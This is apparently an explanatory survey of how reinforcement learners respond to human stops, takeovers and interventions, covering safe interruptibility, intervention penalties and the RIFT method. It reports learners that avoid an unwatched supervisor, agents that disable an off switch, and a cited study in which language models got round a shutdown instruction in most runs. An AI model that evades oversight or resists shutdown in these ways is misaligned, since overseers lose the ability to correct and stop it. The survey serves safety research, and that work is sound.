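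The team used four simulated tasks in which the programmed reward leads to bad behaviour. In one, automated cars rewarded for average traffic speed learn to block a motorway slip road so that other vehicles can't join. In another, a robot doesn't water tomatoes but visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered. The other two involve insulin doses and pandemic restrictions. After two rounds, the method had much higher true returns than all the alternatives in three tasks. In the traffic task, it matched the best alternative, which learned a reward from scratch.

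But the feedback was plentiful, with 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. A program generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. The averages come from three training runs. The method can also stop too early, because once the policy beats the reference policy, the comparisons may agree with the repaired reward even though a better policy exists.

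Comparisons would help the delivery robot because they show people trips that nobody watched. If the reference policy takes the long route, people first compare that route with the short one and prefer the long one. The correction lowers the short route's reward, so the robot switches to the back route. In the next round, people compare the back route with the long one and can object to the back route too, without anyone standing at the rear gate.

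Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also learn a correction to the programmed reward from comparisons. They derive it from Bayes' rule, with the programmed reward as the centre of the robot's initial beliefs, so larger corrections need stronger evidence. In practice they limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step, which also limits how much human feedback can change the reward. If four steps of the short route pass the school, the correction can subtract at most 4 points there, which is not enough to offset the 12 extra steps of the long route. The rest would have to come from changing the reward on other streets.

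Adding a reasonable handwritten reward made learning from comparisons much less sensitive to wrong answers. In a simulated button-pressing task with 10% of the answers wrong, a robot succeeded 16.0% of the time when it learned from comparisons alone and 98.8% of the time when it also had the handwritten reward. With 15% wrong, the rates were 2.3% and 46.0%.

Five volunteers also answered 400 questions about a window-opening task, and the robot with the handwritten reward again learned faster. The screen showed them each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so their answers weren't purely their own judgement. Policies trained in simulation on computer-generated answers were also tested on a real arm. After 600,000 training steps, the combined method picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85% of trials, while the version without a handwritten reward never succeeded.

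Cao and colleagues found that their robot could learn even when they reversed the sign of the programmed reward. But the method failed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on the tomato task. The robot went straight to the sprinkler every time, so the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along the way, and the robot never learned about the rest. The correction can probably fix a bad reward only if the robot's attempts, or those of a reference policy, include better behavior for people to choose.

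### Where the inference can go wrong

The formula for stops doesn't allow for inattention. If the supervisor stops the robot on one trip in five, the formula implies that βD = −1.4, meaning that people would rather the robot drove on than stood still. But the supervisor may strongly object to the robot driving on and have been looking elsewhere on the other four trips. The robot therefore needs a separate estimate of how often the supervisor is watching, instead of leaving attentiveness implicit in λ.

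Wrong assumptions about how people choose can do more damage than human irrationality itself. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that robots learned much less when they wrongly assumed people were rational apart from random errors. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, and a robot that assumes they are rational concludes that they prefer the small one. The wrong assumption affected learning more than the type of bias did when the robot knew which bias the person had. Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can, in contrived cases, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion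 to the error in the model, so better models should help.

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the signals are independent given the person's goal. One stop makes the school explanation 20 times more likely relative to no objection, so three independent stops make it 8,000 times more likely. But if all three happened on the same morning because of roadworks, they should count as little more than one stop.

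A missing explanation is harder to fix, because more data doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the robot initially gives some probability to the true reward or something close to it. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, and they note that if the robot knew terrain only by its colour values, probably no such sum would express the right preferences. A delivery robot whose map doesn't mark schools has the same problem. It could consider more explanations, but then it would need more evidence to choose between them.

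The calculations also need a lot of computing power. To judge how likely a designer was to write a particular reward, the robot has to solve a planning problem for each alternative to find the behaviour it would have produced. The method from Krasheninnikov and colleagues needs a complete round of reward inference for every sample, and they tested it only in a small environment with known rules. The repair methods avoid most of this computation by keeping one best estimate of the reward, or a small group of estimates, but they lose the detailed record of uncertainty that would help the robot decide when to be careful.

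A different objection, from Frye and Feige's *PARENTING* (2019), is that inferring a reward doesn't by itself make training safe, because an agent may still try dangerous actions repeatedly while it learns to maximise that reward. They train the policy directly on people's choices between actions. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent may pause and offer a person two actions, and the person can reject both. A robot that infers rewards could take the same precaution. The delivery robot, which starts with even odds that people object to it near the school, could ask before its first trip past the gate.

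## Learners designed to ignore interventions

Until now, a stop has added no time to the delivery robot's trip. Suppose instead that the supervisor holds the robot at the front gate for 30 steps whenever it is stopped. The robot loses a point per step, and the short route now takes 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 26 steps on average, while the back route still takes 24. The robot therefore switches to the back route and drives past the unwatched rear gate, although no one has added a penalty to the reward.

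The delay has the same effect as an intervention penalty of λ = 30, but nobody chose that value, which depends on how long the supervisor happens to hold the robot. With delays under 20 steps, the robot would stay on the short route. However long the delay, it would never take the long route, because the back route is 8 steps shorter.

Interventions can teach a learner unwanted behavior even when the person fully agrees with the programmed goal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor job to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the person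 only wanted to get it out of the rain.

### A car rewarded for avoiding takeovers

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used this effect on purpose. They trained a real car to follow a lane, with a reward equal to its forward speed. The episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the car could increase its return only by driving further without a takeover.

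The car's critic learned from this target:

r + γ(1 − d)Q(s′, a′)

Here d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The team used γ = 0.9, so a car that earned 1 point per step indefinitely would have an expected return of 10. If the driver takes over, the episode ends, so d = 1 and the return is only the 1 point from the current step. The car loses its future reward, although the takeover itself carries no penalty.

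On a 250-metre stretch of private road, the best version drove the whole route without a takeover after 11 training episodes, which took about 15 minutes. A car that only drove straight needed a takeover every 23 metres. Kendall and colleagues point out that a car trained with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, and that as it improves, takeovers become so rare that it has little left to learn from.

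Even in this design, some takeovers should not count, such as those made because another driver wanted to use the road. The team added an "undo" function that restored the model to its state before the episode, but someone had to decide each time whether the takeover was the car's fault.

### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong would rather have the learner disregard all interruptions. They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't keep it from learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as an event in the environment. The probability that the robot carries out action a in state s is then

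θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s)

I(s), a number between 0 and 1, indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the operator has pressed the stop button or the robot is at the edge of a cliff. θ caps the probability that an interruption then starts. Both are part of the robot's own software, and neither describes how likely a person is to press the button. π_INT is the policy the robot follows during the interruption, such as stopping, and π is the learner's own policy. For every situation the interrupted learner reaches, the definition compares the return π would get from there without further interruptions with the best return possible. This gap must shrink to zero over time for every choice of I and π_INT.

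The learner also has to find out what happens when nobody interrupts it. If the operator stopped the robot every time at some junction, it could never learn what lies beyond. The definition therefore allows θ to start below 1, as long as it rises towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one such schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, is sufficient, where t is the number of steps so far. With c′ = 1, the stop button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, which is hard to accept for a safety device. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), explains that such slow schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ can rise faster in practice. The delivery robot's button would never have to fail, because the supervisor already lets four in five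 short trips go ahead.

The main argument for safe interruptibility is that people should be able to stop a robot for any reason without worrying about what the stop will teach it. They may want to take it out of a delicate situation or borrow it for another task. El Mhamdi and colleagues remark that installing a kill switch is technically easy, and that the hard part is training a learner that doesn't learn to avoid it. Safe interruptibility also helps the delivery robot's supervisor. A robot that doesn't learn from the stops keeps using the front gate, where the supervisor can see it and stop it again, while one that learns from the delays moves to the rear gate.

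### Why Q-learning ignores the stops and Sarsa doesn't

Whether the delivery robot switches routes depends on one term in its update rule. Suppose the front gate is 10 steps from the door, and count a stop as a single action, "wait", which takes 30 steps before the robot drives on. At the gate, driving on has a value of −10 and waiting has a value of −40. The two algorithms then compute different targets for the step that brings the robot to the gate:

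Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′) = −1 + max(−10, −40) = −11

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, action carried out) = −1 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −17 on average

Q-learning learns that waiting is worse than driving on, so the maximum in its update leaves out the value of waiting. Sarsa's update uses the value of whatever the robot did next, including the waits that the supervisor imposed. This difference propagates back to the depot, where Q-learning values the short route at −20 and takes it, while Sarsa values it at −26 and takes the back route at −24.

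El Mhamdi and colleagues call update rules like Q-learning's "neutral". Q-learning's update uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Given the state and action, the reward and next state don't depend on whether the robot or a person chose the action. Sarsa's update isn't neutral because it also uses the next action, which depends on whether the robot or a person chooses it.

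Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. They also show that a small change, which they call Safe Sarsa, makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Safe Sarsa draws the next action in the update from the learner's own policy, even if a person overrode that policy. At the gate, it would use the −10 for driving on and get −11, as Q-learning does.

These proofs assume a finite number of states and a table with a separate value for every action in every state, so they don't directly cover neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised learner that no real computer could run. This learner comes to act optimally in any deterministic environment that a program can describe. They present it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. The result shows that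 resistance isn't inevitable, but ordinary training might still produce it.

Q-learning also loses the property if the system logs a stop incorrectly. Suppose the system logs "drive on" whenever the robot chose to drive on, even if the supervisor then held it for 30 steps. The estimate for driving on becomes 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −16, and Q-learning values the short route at −26 too. The system has to log the action the robot carried out. Recording had a similar effect on the car that learned to drive in a day. Its algorithm was off-policy, like Q-learning, but it still learned from takeovers because the system recorded each one as the end of the episode.

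### Deleting interrupted trips

A simpler idea is to delete every interrupted trip from the training data. This works if the supervisor stops the robot at random, because the remaining trips all take 20 steps. It fails when people interrupt for a reason that would also have affected the rest of the trip. Suppose a crowd blocks the pavement on one in five trips along the short route and would delay the robot by 30 steps if it drove on, and the supervisor stops the robot on exactly those trips. Without a supervisor, the short route would take 26 steps on average. After the deletions, the average in the data is 20, so the robot takes the short route when the back route would be faster.

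*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an online post, gives a small example with the same structure. Ignoring discounting, the first action leads to an average reward of 1/2 and the second to 1/3. The second action leads to 2/3 whenever the learner avoids a certain state. If a person interrupts every time the learner enters that state, and the engineers delete those episodes, only the 2/3 remains in the data for the second action. The learner then switches to that action, which also leads to more interruptions.

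The undo function in Kendall and colleagues' car also deletes episodes. This does no harm if other drivers turn up regardless of how the car behaves. But if driving slowly made other drivers more likely to want to pass, deleting those episodes would remove evidence of one disadvantage of driving slowly.

*Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* gives an algorithm that reweights episodes instead of deleting them. To evaluate an action, it multiplies the return that followed by

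π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)

for every later action in the episode. Here π is the policy under evaluation and ρ is the behaviour that produced the data, interruptions included. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot on nine crowded trips in ten, and the policy under evaluation always drives on. The stopped trips get a weight of 0, since the policy never chooses to wait, and each crowded trip that went ahead gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The average comes back to the correct 26 steps. However, it rests on the one short trip in fifty that was crowded and went ahead, so the estimate would take a long time to settle. If the supervisor stopped every crowded trip, there would be nothing to reweight.

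A different bias appears when several learners share an environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely, but it loses more when Adam brakes, so it learns to stay close. Adam then can't brake safely on a snowy road. A safely interruptible algorithm in each car wouldn't prevent this, because Adam's braking is part of the environment in which Bob's car learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the cars can avoid the bias if they receive a signal whenever one of them is interrupted and discard the affected observations.

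### Which training objectives ignore overrides

Researchers first explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by saying that one is off-policy and the other on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong, since a version of Sarsa that ignores overrides is still on-policy. They extend the usual model of an environment with a function

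P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, this is simply the probability that the policy gives to a. If the delivery robot's policy is to drive on at the gate, P_A is 0.8 for driving on and 0.2 for waiting. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the robot's neural network before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt then ask what each training objective leads to in the long run.

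P_A doesn't appear in the equation that Q-learning solves for the optimal value function, so Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions. The same is true of virtual Sarsa, the version of Sarsa that draws the next action from the learner's own policy.

Standard Sarsa, here called empirical Sarsa, accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. Suppose the supervisor at the gate often blocks full speed but never half speed. Empirical Sarsa may avoid the gate, but once there it would still choose full speed, because its estimate for that action comes from the times the robot actually drove at full speed.

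Methods that compare whole policies by the total reward they earn adapt to overrides in both ways. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and move towards those that earn the most. They don't model states or actions, so an override affects learning only by changing the total reward. With enough practice, such a method would find both the back route and driving past the gate at half speed.

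### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds they adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the original Off-Switch world, a robot loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a corridor. Episodes last at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the robot until the episode ends. The robot can disable this interruption by stepping on a button, which lies on a longer path. Pressing the button gives the highest average return, but people would want the robot to leave it alone.

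In Whisky-Gold, a learner walks towards gold worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, nine out of ten of its later moves are random, and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here people would want the learner to avoid the flask. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and made the random moves lead mostly away from the gold.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
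|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm did what people would want in both worlds. Q-learning values the whisky at 5 points plus a straight walk to the gold, because its update assumes that the learner will carry out the moves it chooses. The same assumption makes it leave the off switch alone. In a third environment, where a supervisor's decision to block an action depended on the whole policy, the algorithms again responded to overrides as expected from their training objectives.

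A designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds, but only by deciding beforehand what the learner should ignore. The system would record the imposed action at the off switch and the intended action after the whisky, so that Q-learning treats the random moves as a property of the world. Suppose a worn wheel stalls the delivery robot for 30 steps on one short trip in five, the same delay that the supervisor causes. The engineers would want the robot to avoid the stalls but not the supervisor, which is only possible if its log distinguishes between the two.

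Leike and colleagues had earlier trained two neural-network learners in the original worlds. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an advanced form of Q-learning, didn't. This was only true when Rainbow learned from the action that the robot carried out, which required a small change to the software. They also switched off one of Rainbow's usual features, multi-step returns. With this feature, the target contains the rewards of the next few steps before it turns to the value estimate, for example

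r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s′, a′)

Rainbow learns from three-step returns, so if a person intervenes during those steps, the lost reward enters the learning target directly. With these returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, and it would probably begin to learn from interruptions too. Engineers therefore can't assume that every learner in the Q-learning family is safely interruptible, because a feature that speeds up learning may remove that property.

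### What the robot fails to learn

A learner that ignores interventions also learns nothing from them. The delivery robot keeps taking the short route past the school, and the supervisor still has to stop it on one trip in five. After a thousand trips and about two hundred stops, the robot is no less likely to take that route than it was at the start.

That is the intended result if the programmed reward is right, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. They ask how to keep interruptions from distorting a correctly specified task, but the supervisor at the school gate is disputing the task itself. The robot can learn from that objection only if it arrives in another form, such as a change to the reward, a rule in a shield or an answer to a question. Safe interruptibility is compatible with all of these. The company could read the log of stops once a month and decide which of them should change the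 reward, while the robot continues to ignore them in its own updates.

The robot also loses some of the reward it is supposed to maximise. It values the short route at 20 steps, but with the delays its trips take 26 on average, 2 more than on the back route. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" in lower performance, and that whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how common resistance to shutdown is. In this example the loss is small, and accepting it keeps the robot where someone can watch it.

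Some interruptions are predictable, and a robot should prepare for them. If the company switches its robots off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it might set out with a parcel at 1:55 and be switched off on the way. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open and suspect that it needs a completely different solution.

### Policy-gradient methods and language models

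Most developers use policy-gradient methods for the reinforcement learning of language models. These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. *ZeroHero* (2026), for example, trains small language agents with PPO, a common method of this type. For each response, the system computes an advantage Â, which is roughly the return minus the critic's estimate, and maximises the average of

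min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â]

ρ measures how much more likely the response has become since the system collected the data. Clipping keeps any single update from changing the policy too much. The formula does not remove the effect of an interruption, because the lost reward is already part of Â.

Suppose the delivery robot uses such a method and currently takes the short and back routes equally often. With the delays, its average return is −25. A short trip returns −20 without a stop, an advantage of +5, and −50 with a stop, an advantage of −25. On average, the short route's advantage is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 = −1, while the back route's is +1. The robot gradually moves to the back route, as it did with Sarsa. Leaving the supervisor's action out of the update wouldn't prevent this, because the delay also lowers the return of the robot's earlier decision to turn towards the gate.

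The guarantees for Q-learning don't carry over to methods that search for a policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues say policy-gradient methods are not, and A2C, which pressed the button in their test, is a policy-gradient method.

Policy-gradient methods do not always behave like methods that compare whole policies, either. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment reversed the learner's preferences, so that the actions its policy favoured were carried out least often. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa ignored the reversal, always chose the action worth 1 and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to favour the action worth −1 and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between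 the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to future work.

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) summarises Orseau and Armstrong's idea as having the learner update, after an interruption, as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. This suggests a possible repair for policy-gradient methods. Engineers could cut the record of a stopped trip at the gate and fill in the critic's estimate for the rest. The robot has lost 10 points by the gate, and the critic's estimate for driving on is −10, so a stopped trip counts as −20, like any other short trip. Kendall and colleagues cut their car's record in the same way but filled in zero, which is why the car learned to avoid takeovers. The repair would depend on the critic's accuracy, and if the supervisor stopped every crowded trip, the critic would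 never learn how long the crowd delays the robot.

Recent work on "interruptible" language models mostly measures how well a model copes with an interruption, not whether training on interrupted attempts teaches it to avoid them. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models' reasoning by cutting it off or adding new information. Performance fell by up to 60% when the new information came late. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents whose users change the task halfway, and finds that most of the adaptation happens within about ten actions of the interruption.

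Shutdown tests give more direct evidence about whether training teaches models to avoid interruption. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once they were given instructions on how to let the shutdown happen. If training had taught these models a strong habit of avoiding interruption, clearer instructions would probably not have removed it so easily. The results fit better with the explanation that the models were trying to finish their assigned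 task. But the experiments didn't vary how often people had interrupted the models during training, so they can't show what models would learn from policy-gradient training on interrupted attempts.

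## Whether avoiding interventions teaches the task

An intervention penalty gives a learner a reason to change its behaviour, but it may not change in the way the supervisor wanted. The earlier calculation of λ for the delivery robot compared only the short route with the long one. If all three routes are open and stops again take no time, the expected returns are as follows.

| λ | Short: −20 − 0.2λ | Back | Long | Robot takes |
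|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −24 | −32 | short |
| 10 | −22 | −24 | −32 | short |
| 30 | −26 | −24 | −32 | back |
| 60 | −32 | −24 | −32 | back |
| 600 | −140 | −24 | −32 | back |

The robot takes the short route when λ is below 20 and the back route, past the unwatched gate, when λ is above 20. No value of λ makes it take the long route, because the back route never incurs a penalty and always scores 8 points more. Limiting the average number of stops gives the same result, since the back route meets even a limit of zero.

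Interventions may become rarer because the learner is avoiding the harm, as the robot would on the long route, or because it is avoiding the person's attention, as it does on the back route. The learner may also be staying out of the whole area where people tend to step in, including places where it has useful work. For example, people might accept deliveries to a bakery next to the front gate if the robot drives slowly, but a robot that can decline jobs could end the stops by refusing the bakery's parcels instead of slowing down. The supervisor would log fewer stops in all three cases.

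### The behaviours with the fewest interventions

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain this ambiguity by treating each policy as a point in space. The coordinates are how often the policy takes each action a in each state s:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the learner is in s and takes a at step t)

Later steps count for less, as they do in the return, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents.

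If φ(s, a) is the probability that a person intervenes after action a in state s, the policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The intervention rate is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so policies with the same rate lie on a plane. Lowering the rate moves the plane across the solid until it touches only a corner, an edge or a whole side. Each of these is called a face, and the last face the plane touches contains every policy with the lowest possible intervention rate.

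In a simplified version of the delivery robot example, a policy is a mixture of three routes whose shares add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle with one route at each corner. The robot's stop rate is 0.2 times the share of trips that take the short route. The rate is therefore zero everywhere on the edge between the back route and the long route, and a learner that only minimises stops has no reason to prefer one point on that edge to another. If a second supervisor stood at the rear gate, the rate would be zero only at the long route's corner.

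Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true return between two policies on this face. A smaller difference means more informative interventions. If people consider a trip past either gate as bad as 20 extra steps, the true return is −44 for the back route and −32 for the long one, so the difference is 12 points. It would be 0 with the second supervisor. An expert who stops every action that differs from the best one leaves a single policy on the face, while one who only stops one bad action in one state leaves a great many. Designers usually can't calculate this measure because it requires the true reward, but it explains when avoiding interventions is enough.

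Random lapses in the supervisor's attention slow learning but don't change which policies are stop-free. A supervisor who stops one short trip in fifty leaves the same edge of the triangle as one who stops one in five. The set of stop-free policies does change if there is a place where nobody ever intervenes. Random lapses matter more when there is also a task reward, because λ then has to be larger.

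The measure compares policies on the face only with each other, so a small face is reassuring only if it contains a good policy. Suppose people mistakenly stop the robot on one long trip in a hundred. The back route is then the only one without stops, so the face shrinks to a single corner and the measure is 0. But the back route has the lowest true return of the three, below even the short route's −40.

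### What a penalty leaves open

A learner that minimises interventions acquires some foresight. It avoids actions that people stop, and also actions that nobody stops but that make a later intervention inevitable. The penalty doesn't help it choose among the policies that minimise interventions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if these policies produce at least two different patterns of behaviour, then for any rule that picks one pattern, there is some true goal for which that choice isn't the best.

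In practice, the choice depends on the learning algorithm. RLIF learns from the intervention penalty alone, and its algorithm gives a small bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration. As that bonus shrinks towards zero, the learner approaches the most random policy that still avoids interventions. If the delivery robot chose its route at a single junction, it would take the back route on half its trips and the long route on the rest.

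The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It begins with a policy π₀ that already has some skill at the task, usually from imitating demonstrations, and maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities in a state differ from those of the starting policy, π₀, and ω sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. This objective can't lead to more interventions than π₀ had. π₀ has zero divergence from itself, so a policy that differs from it can score higher only by having fewer interventions.

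Suppose the delivery robot's starting policy imitates couriers who took the short route on 60% of trips, the back route on 10% and the long route on 30%. For a single choice of route, RIFT multiplies each share by e^(−φ/ω) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| | Short | Back | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| RIFT, ω = 0.1 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| RIFT, ω = 0.01 | 0% | 25% | 75% |

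RIFT removes the short trips but keeps the couriers' ratio of one back trip to three long ones. If the couriers had taken the back route three times as often as the long one, so would the robot. The starting policy has to already favor other routes over the rear gate, because the stops contain no information about it.

In training, RIFT uses the same kind of intervention reward as RLIF and updates the policy with residual Q-learning, an existing method for adapting a policy to an additional reward. An intervention ends the attempt, but the critic still counts the value it expects from the next state. Otherwise, ending the attempt early would by itself teach the policy to avoid interventions, as it did for the car that learned to drive in a day.

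### The lander that stays in the air

The clearest experiment uses *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently on a landing pad. A program acted as the supervisor and stopped the craft whenever it was descending too fast close to the ground. Both RLIF and RIFT learned to avoid being stopped, but only RIFT landed. RLIF stayed away from the ground, and its flight paths varied a lot between training runs.

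This lander avoided the whole region where interventions happen, including the landing pad. A policy that never lands and one that lands gently both avoid interventions, so RLIF was achieving its objective.

When the program intervened only because of the craft's horizontal position or movement, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground, which those rules didn't cover. In another variation, the program also stopped the kind of descent the expert would make. RIFT then learned to descend more slowly and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed, although neither the expert nor the starting policy had done this.

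Pronovost and colleagues also directly varied how informative the interventions were. A simulated expert, trained on the true reward, stopped the learner when its action was worse than the expert's by more than a threshold B. In *Lunar Lander*, with thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, RLIF performed well when the threshold was low and worse as it rose. RIFT improved on its starting policy at every threshold, and its advantage was largest when the interventions were least informative and the starting policy was good. On a simulated running robot, RLIF bounced and moved forward slowly, while RIFT ran faster.

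Further tests made the supervisor late or unreliable. The table gives selected success rates in per cent.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62 | 99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31 | 99 |
| Misses 99% of them | 20 | 95 |
| Mistaken stop in 60% of episodes | 56 | 95 |
| Mistaken stop in 90% of episodes | 67 | 91 |
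| Mistaken stop in 99% of episodes | 59 | 61 |

Many of RLIF's rates have margins of error of about 20 percentage points, so its small rises and falls mean little, but the collapse at a delay of 32 steps is clear. At that delay, the penalty arrives so long after the mistake that the learner has trouble connecting the two. RIFT probably avoids this collapse because the starting policy still favours sensible actions when the penalty is hard to interpret.

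Missed stops did little harm to RIFT, since a random miss only makes the average penalty smaller, and bad behaviour that lasts many steps gives the supervisor many chances to notice it. Mistaken stops do more damage because they cut the attempt short, so the learner never sees what would have come next. When 99% of episodes contained a mistaken stop, RIFT no longer had a clear advantage. All these errors were random, and none of the tests gave the supervisor a permanent blind spot like the rear gate.

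The weight ω needed little tuning. Performance stayed near its best over a range of one to two orders of magnitude, and the researchers conclude that getting within a factor of ten seems to be enough. The best value was lower when interventions were more informative, because the learner then needed the starting policy less. The researchers used 0.001 for the lander and 0.01 for the two simulated walking and running robots. Having a wide range of workable values is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance how informative a supervisor will be.

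To test this explanation, the researchers trained a starting policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It contained no information beyond what the interventions already provided, so the explanation implied it would not help. The policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. To help, a starting policy therefore has to contain task knowledge that the interventions lack, and a moderate success rate doesn't show that it does.

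### The case for penalties

RLIF assumes that people are more likely to step in when the learner acts badly, which Luo and colleagues consider a mild assumption. Pronovost and colleagues reply that avoiding interventions works reliably only if the interventions are informative enough to determine the task, which is a stronger assumption. The delivery robot example supports this. Every stop at the front gate follows a bad choice of route, so the milder assumption holds, but the penalty still leads the robot to the rear gate.

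But interventions by real people may be more informative than the lander's simulated ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise simulated robot arms on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and its latest action was no worse, on average, just before they did so than at other times. Someone who reacts this way would also intervene when a lander hovered indefinitely, so the lander could no longer avoid interventions by staying in the air. This argument applies only where someone is watching, so it doesn't help at the rear gate.

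Defenders can also point out that few engineers use the penalty alone. A reward for landing would rule out hovering, and a competent starting policy would make it unlikely. Iavorskaia and colleagues found that a small penalty can speed up learning when combined with a success reward and an imitation policy.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, combined the same ingredients on a robot hand with 16 joints. A separate model learned to predict whether the operator would take over at the next step, and the robot learned to prefer actions with a low predicted chance of a takeover. In the final tests, they switched off the operator's takeover pedal so the robot could not succeed by being rescued.

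| Task | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Picking up a Lego piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pulling a drawer open | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Opening a drawer, filling it and closing it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

These robots had learned to do more than avoid the operator. The contribution of the predicted takeovers is less certain, because the same model also predicted rewards, failures and the next state. When the team removed only the penalty on predicted takeovers, the robot needed the operator's help for longer on the two tasks they checked. The team trained each version once per task with a single operator, who took over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace.

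Yin and colleagues kept the predicted takeovers out of the reward. They argue that a penalty there would spread backwards through the critic's estimates and could make the robot avoid harmless positions on the way to an object. They also argue that it would mix the operator's habits into the robot's estimate of how well the task is going. They therefore use the prediction only when updating the policy, and the critic learns from the task reward. This addresses the risk that the robot will avoid a whole region, but they did not compare the two designs experimentally.

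A task reward or starting policy helps only if it favours the right behaviour among those that avoid interventions. A landing reward, for example, favours landing over hovering. But the delivery robot's reward favours the back route over the long one, so adding it to the penalty leads the robot to choose the wrong route.

### An experiment with real supervisors

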